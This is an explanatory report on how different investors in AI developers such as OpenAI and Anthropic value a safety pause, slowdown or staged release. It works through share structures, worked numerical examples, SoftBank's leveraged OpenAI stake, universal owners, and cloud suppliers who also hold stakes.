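# How investors in AI developers disagree over pausing, slowing or staging deployments

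## Who invests in AI developers, and what a pause is

The companies that train the most capable AI models do so largely with investors' money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). Its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. The listing raised $107.3 billion, with $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (The National, 2026).

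Each of these companies therefore has many owners, who came in at different times and paid very different prices. Some owners also work for the developer or sell it computing power. When the developer holds a model back because it isn't confident the model is safe, the delay costs some owners more than others.

### Pause, slowdown and staged release

A pause is a halt to training, internal use or release of a model until the developer meets a stated safety condition. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that would earn $100 million a month, but holds it until outside testers confirm in July that its safeguards work. If customers still want the model, the company earns the same revenue six months later. But in January nobody knows how long the pause will last, so an investor with a deadline has to plan for the possibility that it will last a year.

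In a slowdown, a developer continues development at a lower pace than it could manage. A developer that could release a new model every eight months might move some of its staff and computers to safety research and take twelve months instead, producing two models in two years rather than three. Because development doesn't stop, investors have no specific date on which to object. The cost depends heavily on what rivals do in the meantime.

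Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay of September 2026. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Whether Anthropic would slow down alone is less clear. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would not pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too. On listing day, however, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after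 record IPO*. He did not make that promise conditional on what rivals did, so someone buying shares that week could reasonably have expected Anthropic either to slow down alone or to do so only if the rest of the industry did.

In a staged release, the developer gives a model, or its riskier functions, to small groups first and to wider groups later. For example, it might sell a new model to fifty vetted companies in spring and to everyone else in autumn. Revenue starts at once, but investors lose some early customers. A bank that wanted the model in spring might sign a two-year contract with a competitor, and may never come back. If the developer restricts only some functions, such as tools for finding security holes, it loses only the customers who wanted those. The boundary between a staged release and a pause isn't sharp, because a second stage with no date is in practice a pause for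 everyone outside the first group.

### Who holds the shares

Venture funds usually invest early. *Startup Governance* (Pollman, 2019), a law review article, describes how they work. A venture firm collects money from pension funds, endowments and insurers and buys stakes in young companies. It typically has ten years, sometimes extended by a year or two, to turn those stakes back into cash. The firm earns an annual fee plus a percentage of the profits. Most of the companies it backs disappoint, so the fund depends on one or two huge successes. For example, Sequoia Capital put $60 million into the messaging service WhatsApp and made fifty times its money.

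To get paid, the fund needs a buyer for the whole company or an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Without either, it can sell part of its stake in a tender offer, where the company or a new investor buys shares from existing holders. Menlo Ventures, an early Anthropic backer, had invested about $1 billion since 2023, and press reports before the listing valued its stake at $14 billion or more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

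Late-stage funds invest once a company has customers and revenue. They include hedge funds and mutual funds that in earlier decades would have waited for the IPO. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks each put $2 billion into Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $965 billion. The IPO six months later priced it at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, the May investors had gained at most about half of what they put in, while Menlo's stake was worth roughly fourteen times its investment. Both want an exit, but a fall in price that still left Menlo with a large gain could leave the May investors with a loss.

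A strategic investor also does business with the developer, so it can earn money from the developer every month without selling any shares. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and held a 27% stake that it valued at $135 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI has told prospective investors that Microsoft supplies a substantial part of its financing and computing power, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, from the Russian trade site Sostav, which cites TechCrunch.

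Sovereign funds invest a state's money. Singapore's GIC has put about $4.5 billion into Anthropic since 2025. It holds much the same late-stage shares as a private fund would and sells them in the same ways, but a sovereign fund usually has no outside partners expecting their money back in a particular year.

Employees hold shares or stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They earn these gradually by staying at the company, and until it goes public they can usually sell only in a tender offer. When Facebook went public, employee grants covered shares worth $36.5 billion, by Pollman's figures. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. An engineer may depend on one company for a salary and nearly all their wealth, whereas a venture fund spreads its risk over dozens.

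A foundation can also be an owner. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's commercial arm, had about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has no shareholders of its own to pay, and it sells shares when it wants money for grants. Its 2025 grants came to about $41 million, roughly a four-thousandth of its holdings, so it can wait a long time to sell.

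The last group is public shareholders, who buy ordinary shares on the exchange, usually without a special contract, and can sell them on any trading day. They don't form a bloc either. Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share, trading opened at $111.50, and the first day ended at $97.17. Investors who got shares in the offering were up 17% that evening, while those who bought at the open were down 13%.

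### Money, votes and who collects first

Ownership usually combines cash-flow rights and control rights, but a contract can separate them. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to money from the company, such as dividends and the proceeds of a sale. Control rights allow the holder to vote, appoint directors or withhold consent. With one ordinary class of shares, a holder of 10% has 10% of both. AI developers have moved far from this arrangement. At Anthropic, the co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, while Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of the company without a vote, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported. The size of a stake is therefore a guide to how much a delay might cost its holder, but a poor guide to whether the holder could stop the delay.

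Founders and employees normally hold common stock, the basic kind of share. Outside investors in a private company usually hold preferred stock, which adds contractual rights. The most important of these for payouts is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, the preferred holder can take back its original investment, or some multiple of it, before common holders get anything. The holder can usually either take that sum or convert to common stock and share in the sale price. Each funding round tends to create a new class of preferred stock with its own terms. Pollman cites a study of 116 private companies valued above $1 billion in which the average company had eight classes of shares.

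Some investors start instead with a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. It pays interest and has a repayment date, and until it converts, its holder ranks ahead of all shareholders. Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic this way. It holds 14.7% after the listing and would hold 23.8% if it converted every note, but it chose to keep an ownership cap in place, which leaves part of its claim as debt. Any account of the co-investors with a stake in a delay therefore has to include holders of convertible claims as well as shareholders.

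When a company lists its shares, preferred stock normally converts to common stock and loses its liquidation preference. In return, investors gain a public market in which to sell, though not immediately. Amazon must hold its Anthropic shares for six months to a year, and the research firm PitchBook expects other holders' lock-ups to end in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports. Conversion can hurt investors who paid a high price, so late investors sometimes negotiate protection. Investors in one round of the payments company Square paid $15.46 a share with a guarantee of at least $18.56 in an IPO. Square listed at $9 and gave them extra shares to make up the difference, which reduced every other shareholder's percentage stake.

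OpenAI's investors are still waiting for a listing. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled one out before 2027 while the company works on safety concerns about more capable systems, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. This delays investors' exit rather than a model, but the two can feel similar to investors whose fund is near the end of its ten-year life. Safety may not be the only reason, since OpenAI had said months earlier that some of its plans would be easier as a private company. By November it was also reportedly raising up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after hoping for at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion.

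### An invented company

Real developers have too many share classes for simple sums, so this example uses a made-up developer with 100 million shares and three kinds of owner.

| Holder | Shares (million) | Type | Price paid per share | Total paid | Value at $100 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | 50 | Common | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $5 billion |
| Early fund | 30 | Preferred | $10 | $300 million | $3 billion |
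| Late investor | 20 | Preferred | $100 | $2 billion | $2 billion |

In this example, each preferred share converts into one common share and has a liquidation preference equal to its purchase price, and the late investor is paid first. At $100 a share, the company is worth $10 billion, the early fund's stake is worth ten times what the fund paid, and the late investor's stake is worth what it paid.

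Now suppose the company's value falls to $6 billion. If a buyer pays that for the whole company, the late investor takes its $2 billion preference, because its 20% share of the price would be only $1.2 billion. That leaves $4 billion for the holders of the other 80 million shares. The early fund converts its preferred stock to 30 million common shares and gets $1.5 billion, which is more than the $300 million it could claim without converting. Founders and employees get $2.5 billion. If the company lists at the same value instead, all the preferred stock converts to common shares, worth $60 each.

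| Holder | Sale for $2 billion | Sale for $6 billion | Listing at $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | $0 | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Early fund | $0 | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Late investor | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The listing column leaves out any new shares the company might sell. The late investor gets $800 million less from the listing than from the sale, and that money goes to the other holders instead. At any value below $10 billion, the late investor would reasonably prefer a sale and the others a listing, even before anyone considers safety.

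### Three disputes over a delay

News coverage of investors and AI safety tends to run together several quarrels that have different people on each side.

One kind of conflict is between investors and management, which Pollman calls "vertical" because it runs up and down the company's hierarchy. Her most dramatic example is Uber, where the venture firm Benchmark, an early investor, sued the founder and former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in August 2017, two months after he resigned. Benchmark accused him of seeking more power on the board while hiding gross mismanagement. The case ended with a new investor putting in billions, a seventeen-seat board and a chance for Benchmark to sell some shares. In an AI developer, the equivalent would be a chief executive who wants to pause and shareholders who want the product released, or the reverse.

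Another conflict is between investors and the public. All the shareholders might agree to release a model whose dangers would fall mainly on people who own no shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. It has also given most of the voting power to its founders and an independent trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which draws on Reuters reporting, describes the arrangement as insulation from investor pressure. That description treats investors as a group that wants the same thing, which is reasonable when the concern is harm to outsiders, but it hides any disagreement among investors.

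This report is about disagreement among investors, which Pollman calls "horizontal". Her simplest example closely resembles the invented company: an investor who paid $2 a share will welcome an IPO at $18, but one who paid $20 will not. Sanga and Talley's *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (2021) points out that preferred and common shareholders also clash, particularly over when and how to exit. These tensions tend to multiply with each financing round, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (2025), and the large AI developers have been through many rounds.

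A single decision can set off any of the three disputes. Suppose the invented company's management proposes to hold a finished model for six months. If both outside investors object, their dispute is with management. If management gives way and every owner is willing to release a model that might seriously harm strangers, the owners' dispute is with the public. The two investors may also oppose each other. The early fund may have to return money to its partners next year and want the model on sale before then, while the late investor has no such deadline and fears that an accident would wipe out the premium it paid. One of them may then side with management. No public dispute of exactly this sort between named investors in an AI developer has come to light, so the case for expecting one rests mostly on what each investor holds and when each needs the money.

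## Why investors in the same developer value a delay differently

Two investors with identical stakes in a developer can agree on every fact about its new model and still disagree over management's proposal to pause. They may face different deadlines, and an accident might cost one much more than the other, depending on what else each owns or owes.

### A condition for gaining from a pause

The writer's own model, a deliberately crude one, puts these differences into numbers. An investor gains from a pause if

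(p − q) × L > V × [1 − (1 − s) × e^(−dT)]

The left side is the benefit of pausing. The chance of a serious accident is p if the developer goes ahead and q if it pauses first, and L is the investor's loss if an accident happens. The right side is the cost. V is the value of the stake today, s is the share of that value lost to rivals during the pause, and T is the delay in years. The discount rate d is the yearly return the investor demands for waiting. The term e^(−dT), where e is about 2.718, converts money received later into its value today. At a 25% rate, a dollar that arrives six months late is worth about 88 cents.

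The condition comes from comparing the investor's expected value with and without a pause. If the developer goes ahead, the investor expects V − pL. If the developer pauses, the stake shrinks to (1 − s)V and pays out T years later, so it is worth (1 − s)e^(−dT)V today. Subtracting the expected accident loss, qL, gives (1 − s)e^(−dT)V − qL. The investor is better off with the pause when this exceeds V − pL.

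Two hypothetical holders each have $1 billion in the same developer. A six-month pause would lose each holder 3% of its stake's value to rivals and cut the chance of a serious accident from 8% to 3%. The patient holder would lose more than its stake in an accident because its other assets would also fall in value.

| | Impatient fund | Patient holder |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (d) | 25% | 5% |
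| Loss from an accident (L) | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the pause | $144 million | $54 million |
| Expected loss avoided | $50 million | $75 million |
| Net result | −$94 million | +$21 million |

The next table changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed, and gives the point at which each holder would switch sides.

| Input | Impatient fund supports the pause if | Patient holder opposes the pause if |
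|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | below 4.2% | above 9.5% |
| Length of the delay | under about 1 month | over about 11 months |
| Value lost to rivals | never (it would need a 7.6% gain) | above 5.2% |
| Cut in accident risk | above 14.4 points | below 3.6 points |
| Loss from an accident | above $2.88 billion | below $1.08 billion |

The impatient fund's opposition is hard to shift, because the wait alone would cost it about $118 million even if rivals took nothing. The patient holder's support is more fragile. If its other assets were safe, the pause would cost it $54 million and save it $50 million, so it would narrowly oppose the pause. In this example, a patient investor favours a pause only if it also has other assets at risk.

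The size of an investor's stake doesn't by itself affect how it values a delay. An investor with a $10 million stake and one with a $10 billion stake reach the same conclusion about a delay if an accident would cost each the same multiple of its stake.

The time limits in the table are rough because rivals normally take more value the longer a pause lasts. If they take it steadily at 6% a year, the limits become about two months for the fund and eight for the patient holder. A bigger problem is that the model assumes the whole stake is delayed, when a developer that puts one model on hold keeps selling its others. If the pause holds up only a third of the developer's value, the cost falls to about $68 million for the fund and $38 million for the patient holder. The fund's net loss would then fall from $94 million to $18 million, which it might not think worth a dispute with management.

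### Where the inputs come from

An investor's discount rate depends heavily on how long its fund has left. A ten-year venture fund in its third year can treat a six-month delay as an inconvenience. In its tenth year, it may have to ask its partners for an extension or sell early at whatever price it can get. If the pause pushes a listing past the fund's end date and the fund has to sell at a 20% discount, a $1 billion stake loses $200 million, which is more than the model's $144 million. Because the cost of delay jumps at the deadline, a smooth yearly rate describes it poorly.

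Fund managers also advertise their annualised returns when they raise the next fund. An investor who makes ten times its money in six years has earned about 47% a year, or about 42.5% if it takes six months longer. A late investor who makes 50% in six months has earned 125% a year, but only 50% if it takes a full year. The delay doesn't change either investor's cash gain, but it lowers the late investor's annualised return far more.

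Borrowing adds to the cost of waiting, because interest accrues during the pause and the loan has a repayment date. If a developer halts a model for one month just before a planned listing, it may have to rewrite its disclosures and wait for calmer markets, so investors could wait six months to sell their shares. After a listing, a shareholder who dislikes a pause can sell the same day, though at a price that already reflects the news.

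The condition depends on what a stake is worth now, not on what the investor paid for it, because that money is already spent. But the purchase price can still matter through the contract. In the invented company of the previous section, the late investor collects first. If an accident cut the company's value from $10 billion to $6 billion and a buyer took over, the late investor would still get its $2 billion back, while the early fund would lose half of its $3 billion. The late investor would therefore have no financial reason to pay for a pause that prevented the accident.

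The price a fund paid for its stake also affects its managers, who receive a share of the profits. If that share is 20%, managers who paid $70 million for a stake now worth $1 billion have $186 million in profit share at risk. Managers who paid $1 billion for the same stake have no profit share to lose yet, and a successful launch could earn them one. They might reasonably gamble on an early release when their own investors would rather wait. This is an inference from how such funds pay their managers, not a documented case.

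Beliefs about risk affect the calculation only through the difference between p and q, which is how much the pause reduces the risk. Someone who thinks the model is harmless sees nothing to gain from a pause, and neither does someone who thinks it is very dangerous but that six months of testing won't change that. The patient holder favours the pause if it cuts the risk by five percentage points but opposes it if it cuts the risk by three. Nobody can measure the accident risk of an unreleased model that precisely. Investors can therefore disagree in good faith or choose the estimate that suits their finances, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they had done.

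### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that Masayoshi Son founded and runs, is the best-documented large investor heavily exposed to one developer. It paid for its latest $30 billion of OpenAI shares in three instalments, in April, July and October 2026. These brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). On September 30, before the last instalment, SoftBank valued the $54.6 billion it had invested so far at $99.6 billion.

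The stake's paper value may have risen since. Lee reported in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount* that by November OpenAI was selling new shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation. At that price, 13% would be worth roughly $160 billion.

In the model, a six-month pause would cost SoftBank about $5.4 billion at the September value if it discounts at 5% a year, and $14.3 billion at 25%. Those figures assume the same 3% loss to rivals and a delay to the whole stake, so they are probably too high for a pause of one AI model.

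SoftBank's investments are concentrated, but OpenAI isn't its largest holding. *SoftBank Aktie* (2026), from the German stock site AktienCheck, reports that at the end of September SoftBank valued its stake in the chip designer Arm at 38.16 trillion yen and Vision Fund 2, which holds its OpenAI shares, at 20.07 trillion. But Arm's share price depends partly on hopes for AI. An accident bad enough to frighten investors away from the whole industry could reduce the value of both holdings, so SoftBank's loss might well exceed the value of its OpenAI stake.

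SoftBank also borrowed heavily to buy the shares. It paid the July instalment entirely with a short-term bridge loan, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It has since repaid that loan, partly with longer-term loans. One of these, for $10 billion, requires the borrower to post cash or repay early if the value of OpenAI's preferred shares drops sharply, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*.

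Accounts differ on what secures the loan. Mint called it "backed by" the stake, and Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) called the stake collateral, adding that many of the same lenders had helped pay for the stake. Observer later reported, in more detail, that cash and a SoftBank guarantee secure the loan and that SoftBank hasn't pledged the OpenAI shares. Both versions include the demand for cash after a sharp fall, which matters most for SoftBank's attitude to a delay.

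A delay also matters to SoftBank because of when its loans fall due. The $10 billion loan runs for two years from August 2026. SoftBank signed another two-year loan, for $11.87 billion, in September, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A $25 billion facility secured on Arm shares matures in September 2028. Up to $47 billion therefore falls due within a few weeks in late summer 2028, unless lenders agree to extend. If OpenAI lists in 2027, SoftBank will have shares it can sell or borrow against before then, but it might not if a pause pushes the listing into the second half of 2028.

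SoftBank has plenty of options, though. Its debt at the end of September was 15.9% of the value of its holdings. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the company's own limits as 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* reported that the credit-rating agency S&P, which also counts loans secured on shares, put the figure at 33% for the end of March.

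In March, S&P lowered its outlook for SoftBank's credit to negative, partly because unlisted OpenAI shares made up so much of its portfolio. S&P said listings, including OpenAI's, could help reverse the decision, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's $30 Billion OpenAI Bet Spurs S&P Credit Outlook Cut*. In July, S&P restored the outlook to stable because Arm's share price had risen, although OpenAI had still not listed. So SoftBank can tolerate a late listing when its other assets do well.

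Borrowing against an unlisted stake is harder, however. SoftBank reportedly had to cut a proposed loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. It did secure the $10 billion loan that August. But the cost of insuring SoftBank's bonds against default reached a four-year high in late November, so new loans may now cost it more.

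SoftBank's debt makes waiting expensive, which is a reason to oppose a pause. But it also makes an accident worse, because a crash in OpenAI's value would bring demands for cash just as SoftBank's other AI holdings were falling, and it might have to sell those cheaply. In the example above, an investor who would lose one and a half times its stake in an accident switches between supporting and opposing a pause at a discount rate of 9.5%. SoftBank hasn't published the rate it uses, and its balance sheet doesn't show whether Son would support a pause. In *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)*, Ichimura (2026) describes stress tests of SoftBank's financing and regular monitoring of OpenAI. He attributes the uncertainty in AI to fast innovation, competition and regulation, and doesn't mention an accident or a safety pause.

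Stock prices provide some indirect evidence. On the weekend of September 12, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. The following Monday, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% and closed down 10.7%, while Japan's Nikkei 225 lost 0.8%, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026). Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) also linked the fall to these calls.

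But Altman had also ruled out a listing in 2026, as NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%* reported, and news of the $11.87 billion loan came out the same day. Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* quoted a strategist at Daiwa Securities who pointed to doubts about OpenAI's value. It is impossible to say how much each contributed to the fall. At most, the fall supports the view that SoftBank's own shareholders expected to lose from slower development, a later listing or both, though Son may have thought differently.

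On December 4, SoftBank's shares swung from a 15% gain to a 10.3% loss within a day for a reason unrelated to safety. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was missing its fourth-quarter revenue target by nearly 20%. The newspaper attributed the shortfall to a weak start for the new model GPT-6.2, according to another AktienCheck report, *SoftBank Aktie*. A revenue shortfall evidently worries SoftBank's shareholders whatever its cause, so a safety pause that delayed a major product would probably worry them too.

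### Limited liability

Shareholders usually can't lose more than the value of their shares. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $200 billion of damage, victims can take at most the company's assets, not the shareholders' houses or other investments. According to the limited-liability argument, shareholders give too little weight to harm to others because they keep all the gains from a risky release but bear only part of the damage.

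The owners of the invented company, worth $10 billion, can prefer to release without being reckless. Suppose they are all patient, with a 5% discount rate, and own nothing else that an accident would damage. A six-month pause would cost them about $540 million and save them an expected $500 million by cutting the accident risk by five points, so they prefer to release. The same pause would spare the public an expected $10 billion of harm, almost twenty times its cost to the owners.

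The argument about limited liability weakens as developers grow. Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on the stock market in early December 2026, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), so its shareholders could in principle pay for $200 billion of damage several times over before limited liability protected them. In practice, victims would have to prove in court that a model caused their losses, and some harms, such as a small rise in fraud spread over millions of people, would mostly never reach a court. If victims recovered only a tenth of the $200 billion, shareholders would bear $20 billion and avoid the other $180 billion for reasons unrelated to limited liability. For the largest developers, losses that victims can't recover are therefore probably a bigger problem than limited liability, except in a catastrophe that costs trillions.

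Some investors also give up part of their protection against losses. SoftBank guarantees the loan tied to OpenAI's value, so the lenders can claim against SoftBank's other assets, but it does not guarantee its loan against Arm shares. Shareholders can also have non-financial reasons for caution, such as a founder's belief that a model could kill large numbers of people, possibly including the founder's own family.

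### Universal owners

Some pension funds and other large investors own a small part of nearly every listed company. Advocates of responsible investment call them universal owners, and argue that they have a financial reason to care about the harm a company does to others, because much of it falls on other companies they own. If a developer's model helps criminals shut down hospitals and banks, the developer may not have to pay for most of the damage, but a universal owner could still lose money on its shares in the hospital companies and banks.

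The patient holder could be this kind of investor, such as a pension fund with $500 billion, of which $1 billion is in the developer. An accident that wiped out the stake and took 0.1% off the fund's other holdings would cost it about $1.5 billion, the figure in the table. If the accident took 1% off those holdings, the loss would be about $6 billion. The fund would then favour a six-month pause that cut the risk by only one percentage point, and even an impatient owner with a 25% discount rate would favour the pause if it cut the risk by 2.4 points.

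This is a strong argument when an accident would do wide economic damage. But the same fund also owns shares in the chip makers, cloud companies and customers that would lose business during the pause. In the base case, the fund gains $21 million from pausing, about 0.004% of the value of its other holdings. If the pause lowered the value of those holdings by more than that, the fund would lose money overall. A universal owner's view of a pause therefore depends much more on how AI affects the whole economy than on its stake in the developer.

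The market reaction on September 14 gives the argument little support. Broad share indexes might have risen on the slowdown calls if diversified shareholders had thought mainly about avoiding accidents, but the Nikkei fell 0.8% and South Korea's Kospi 3.3%. Neither index was a clean test of expectations for the wider economy, because SoftBank was the biggest cause of the Nikkei's fall and the chip maker SK Hynix lost over 6% in Seoul. Investors may also have doubted that anyone would slow down, and so had little extra safety to price in. One day's prices aren't conclusive, but they are a reason not to assume that broad ownership makes investors welcome a delay.

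Many kinds of harm also don't show up in the value of a portfolio. A fund loses money from an accident only if the accident reduces the value of something the fund owns. Deaths in a country with few listed companies, or lasting damage to elections or privacy, might barely affect it.

Pension funds often leave investment decisions to outside managers and judge them on relative returns, meaning how they do against an index or other managers. Suppose a manager holds $2 billion of the developer when matching the index would require only $1 billion. An accident that takes 0.1% off everything else lowers the index equally, so only the extra $1 billion in the developer affects the manager's relative return. A pause costs the manager $54 million of relative performance and saves it $50 million, so the manager opposes a pause that the pension fund might want. A manager who matches the index has no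 relative stake in the decision.

Managers have some interest in absolute returns because they usually charge a percentage of the money they look after, but the incentive is tiny. At a fee of 0.05% a year, an accident that cost the fund $1.5 billion would cost its manager $750,000 a year. Reducing the probability of that accident by five percentage points would therefore be worth $37,500 a year to the manager. That would cover little of the cost of a campaign at a shareholder meeting, and rival managers would get the same benefit without paying for it.

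The objection is much weaker for a pension or sovereign fund that manages its own money, because it bears the whole loss and still has to pay its pensioners or its government. The universal-owner argument is most convincing for these investors. Even so, a fund with $1 billion in a developer worth $1.6 trillion owns less than 0.1% of it, and management would have little reason to listen unless many other shareholders agreed.

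## Investors who also supply the developer or own its rivals

The largest corporate investors in Anthropic and OpenAI have far more at stake than a diversified pension fund, which has only a small interest in any one AI developer. Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to both developers and have invested in both. Google supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, but also sells a competing model, Gemini.

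Supplying a developer and owning part of its competitor affect an investor's view of a pause in different ways, though news reports often treat them as a single conflict of interest. A strategic investor supplies the developer with computers or chips and wants it to keep spending on them. A cross-holder owns part of both the developer and a competitor, so it recovers some of its loss if customers switch to the competitor. A chip maker with shares in one developer is only a strategic investor, a hedge fund with shares in two is only a cross-holder, and Amazon is both.

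### Stakes and supply contracts

Anthropic's final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). An earlier filing gave slightly higher figures, probably because Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to the $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). The other buyers were Microsoft and four chip companies.

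The supply contracts are larger than most of the investments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a September draft of the prospectus and includes Anthropic's deal with Microsoft. Hindustan Times reported the October terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the rival developer xAI.

| Company | Stake in Anthropic, November 2026 | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Source |
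|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Lichtenberg |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Lichtenberg |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed, apparently below 5% | $31.4 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Asianet Newsable; CNA |
| Nvidia | Undisclosed, apparently below 5% | No published minimum; cloud suppliers buy its chips | Asianet Newsable; CNA |
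| SpaceX | None disclosed | Up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029 | Hindustan Times |

The OpenAI figures are older and come mainly from announcements that OpenAI and its partners made in October 2025 and February 2026. Later share sales have probably reduced Microsoft's percentage.

| Company | Stake in OpenAI | What OpenAI has agreed to buy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | $250 billion of cloud services | Joint announcement, October 2025 |
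| Amazon | Up to $50 billion invested, $35 billion of it subject to conditions | $138 billion of cloud services over about eight years | Joint announcement, February 2026 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested | 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia systems | OpenAI announcement, February 2026 |
| Google | None disclosed | Cloud services of undisclosed value | Press reports, June 2025 |
| SpaceX | None disclosed | None disclosed | |

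Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are both strategic investors and cross-holders. SpaceX supplies Anthropic and competes with it but, as far as anyone has disclosed, isn't an investor, so a fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't hurt SpaceX directly.

Amazon could lose more than its stake alone would indicate, because it still holds notes that convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. Those prices are far below the $83 listing price, so the notes rise and fall in value almost exactly as shares do. Including the notes, a $1 fall in Anthropic's share price costs Amazon about $3.5 billion rather than $1.9 billion. The notes would protect Amazon only in a near-total collapse, when it could demand repayment as a lender.

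### What each kind of delay costs a supplier

During a training pause, a developer still needs computing power to run its existing models for customers, so its supplier keeps earning income from that use. The supplier mainly loses future orders, because a developer with idle chips has little reason to sign for more. Anthropic's commitments grew from more than $417 billion early in 2026 to about $900.9 billion by the time it listed. If a supplier expects another increase like that, its current contracts greatly understate what it could lose from a long training pause.

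When a developer delays a release, it has already paid for the training, but the supplier loses the income from running the new model and any commission on selling it. In 2025 Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

If Anthropic held back a model that would have brought in $10 billion over six months, cloud marketplaces would miss about $4.4 billion of sales, based on their 44% share of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At a commission of 16 cents per dollar, they would lose about $700 million. Their commission may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to these partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when the marketplaces probably handled $7 billion to $8 billion of sales, which would imply a rate of more than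 a third. Even at that rate, the three cloud companies together would lose roughly $1.5 billion, about the same as Amazon alone would lose if Anthropic's shares fell 1%.

The cloud companies might not lose all of that either. A customer who can't get the new Claude model through Amazon may buy an OpenAI model or one of Amazon's own Nova models there instead. Amazon would still collect money from that customer, while an investor with a stake only in Anthropic would get nothing.

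### Who pays for idle computers

According to the prospectus, Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google set minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If a pause halved Anthropic's use of Amazon's computers for six months, Anthropic would still pay for $2.75 billion of capacity it didn't need, at the contract's average pace of $11 billion a year. Amazon would keep revenue that it would lose if the contract charged only for use, and it would save on electricity.

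As a shareholder, Amazon bears 14.6% of the $2.75 billion wasted, or about $400 million, but as the supplier it receives the full $2.75 billion. A venture fund with the same stake would lose the same amount and receive none of that revenue. A fixed commitment therefore shifts the cost of a pause from the supplier to the developer, and so to shareholders who don't also supply the developer.

The minimum gives a supplier only limited protection, because the supplier still loses any spending above it. The protection also depends on the period the minimum covers. If it applies only to the ten-year total, Anthropic could use less during a six-month pause and catch up later without paying for anything it didn't use. If it also applies year by year, Anthropic might have to pay for the idle machines.

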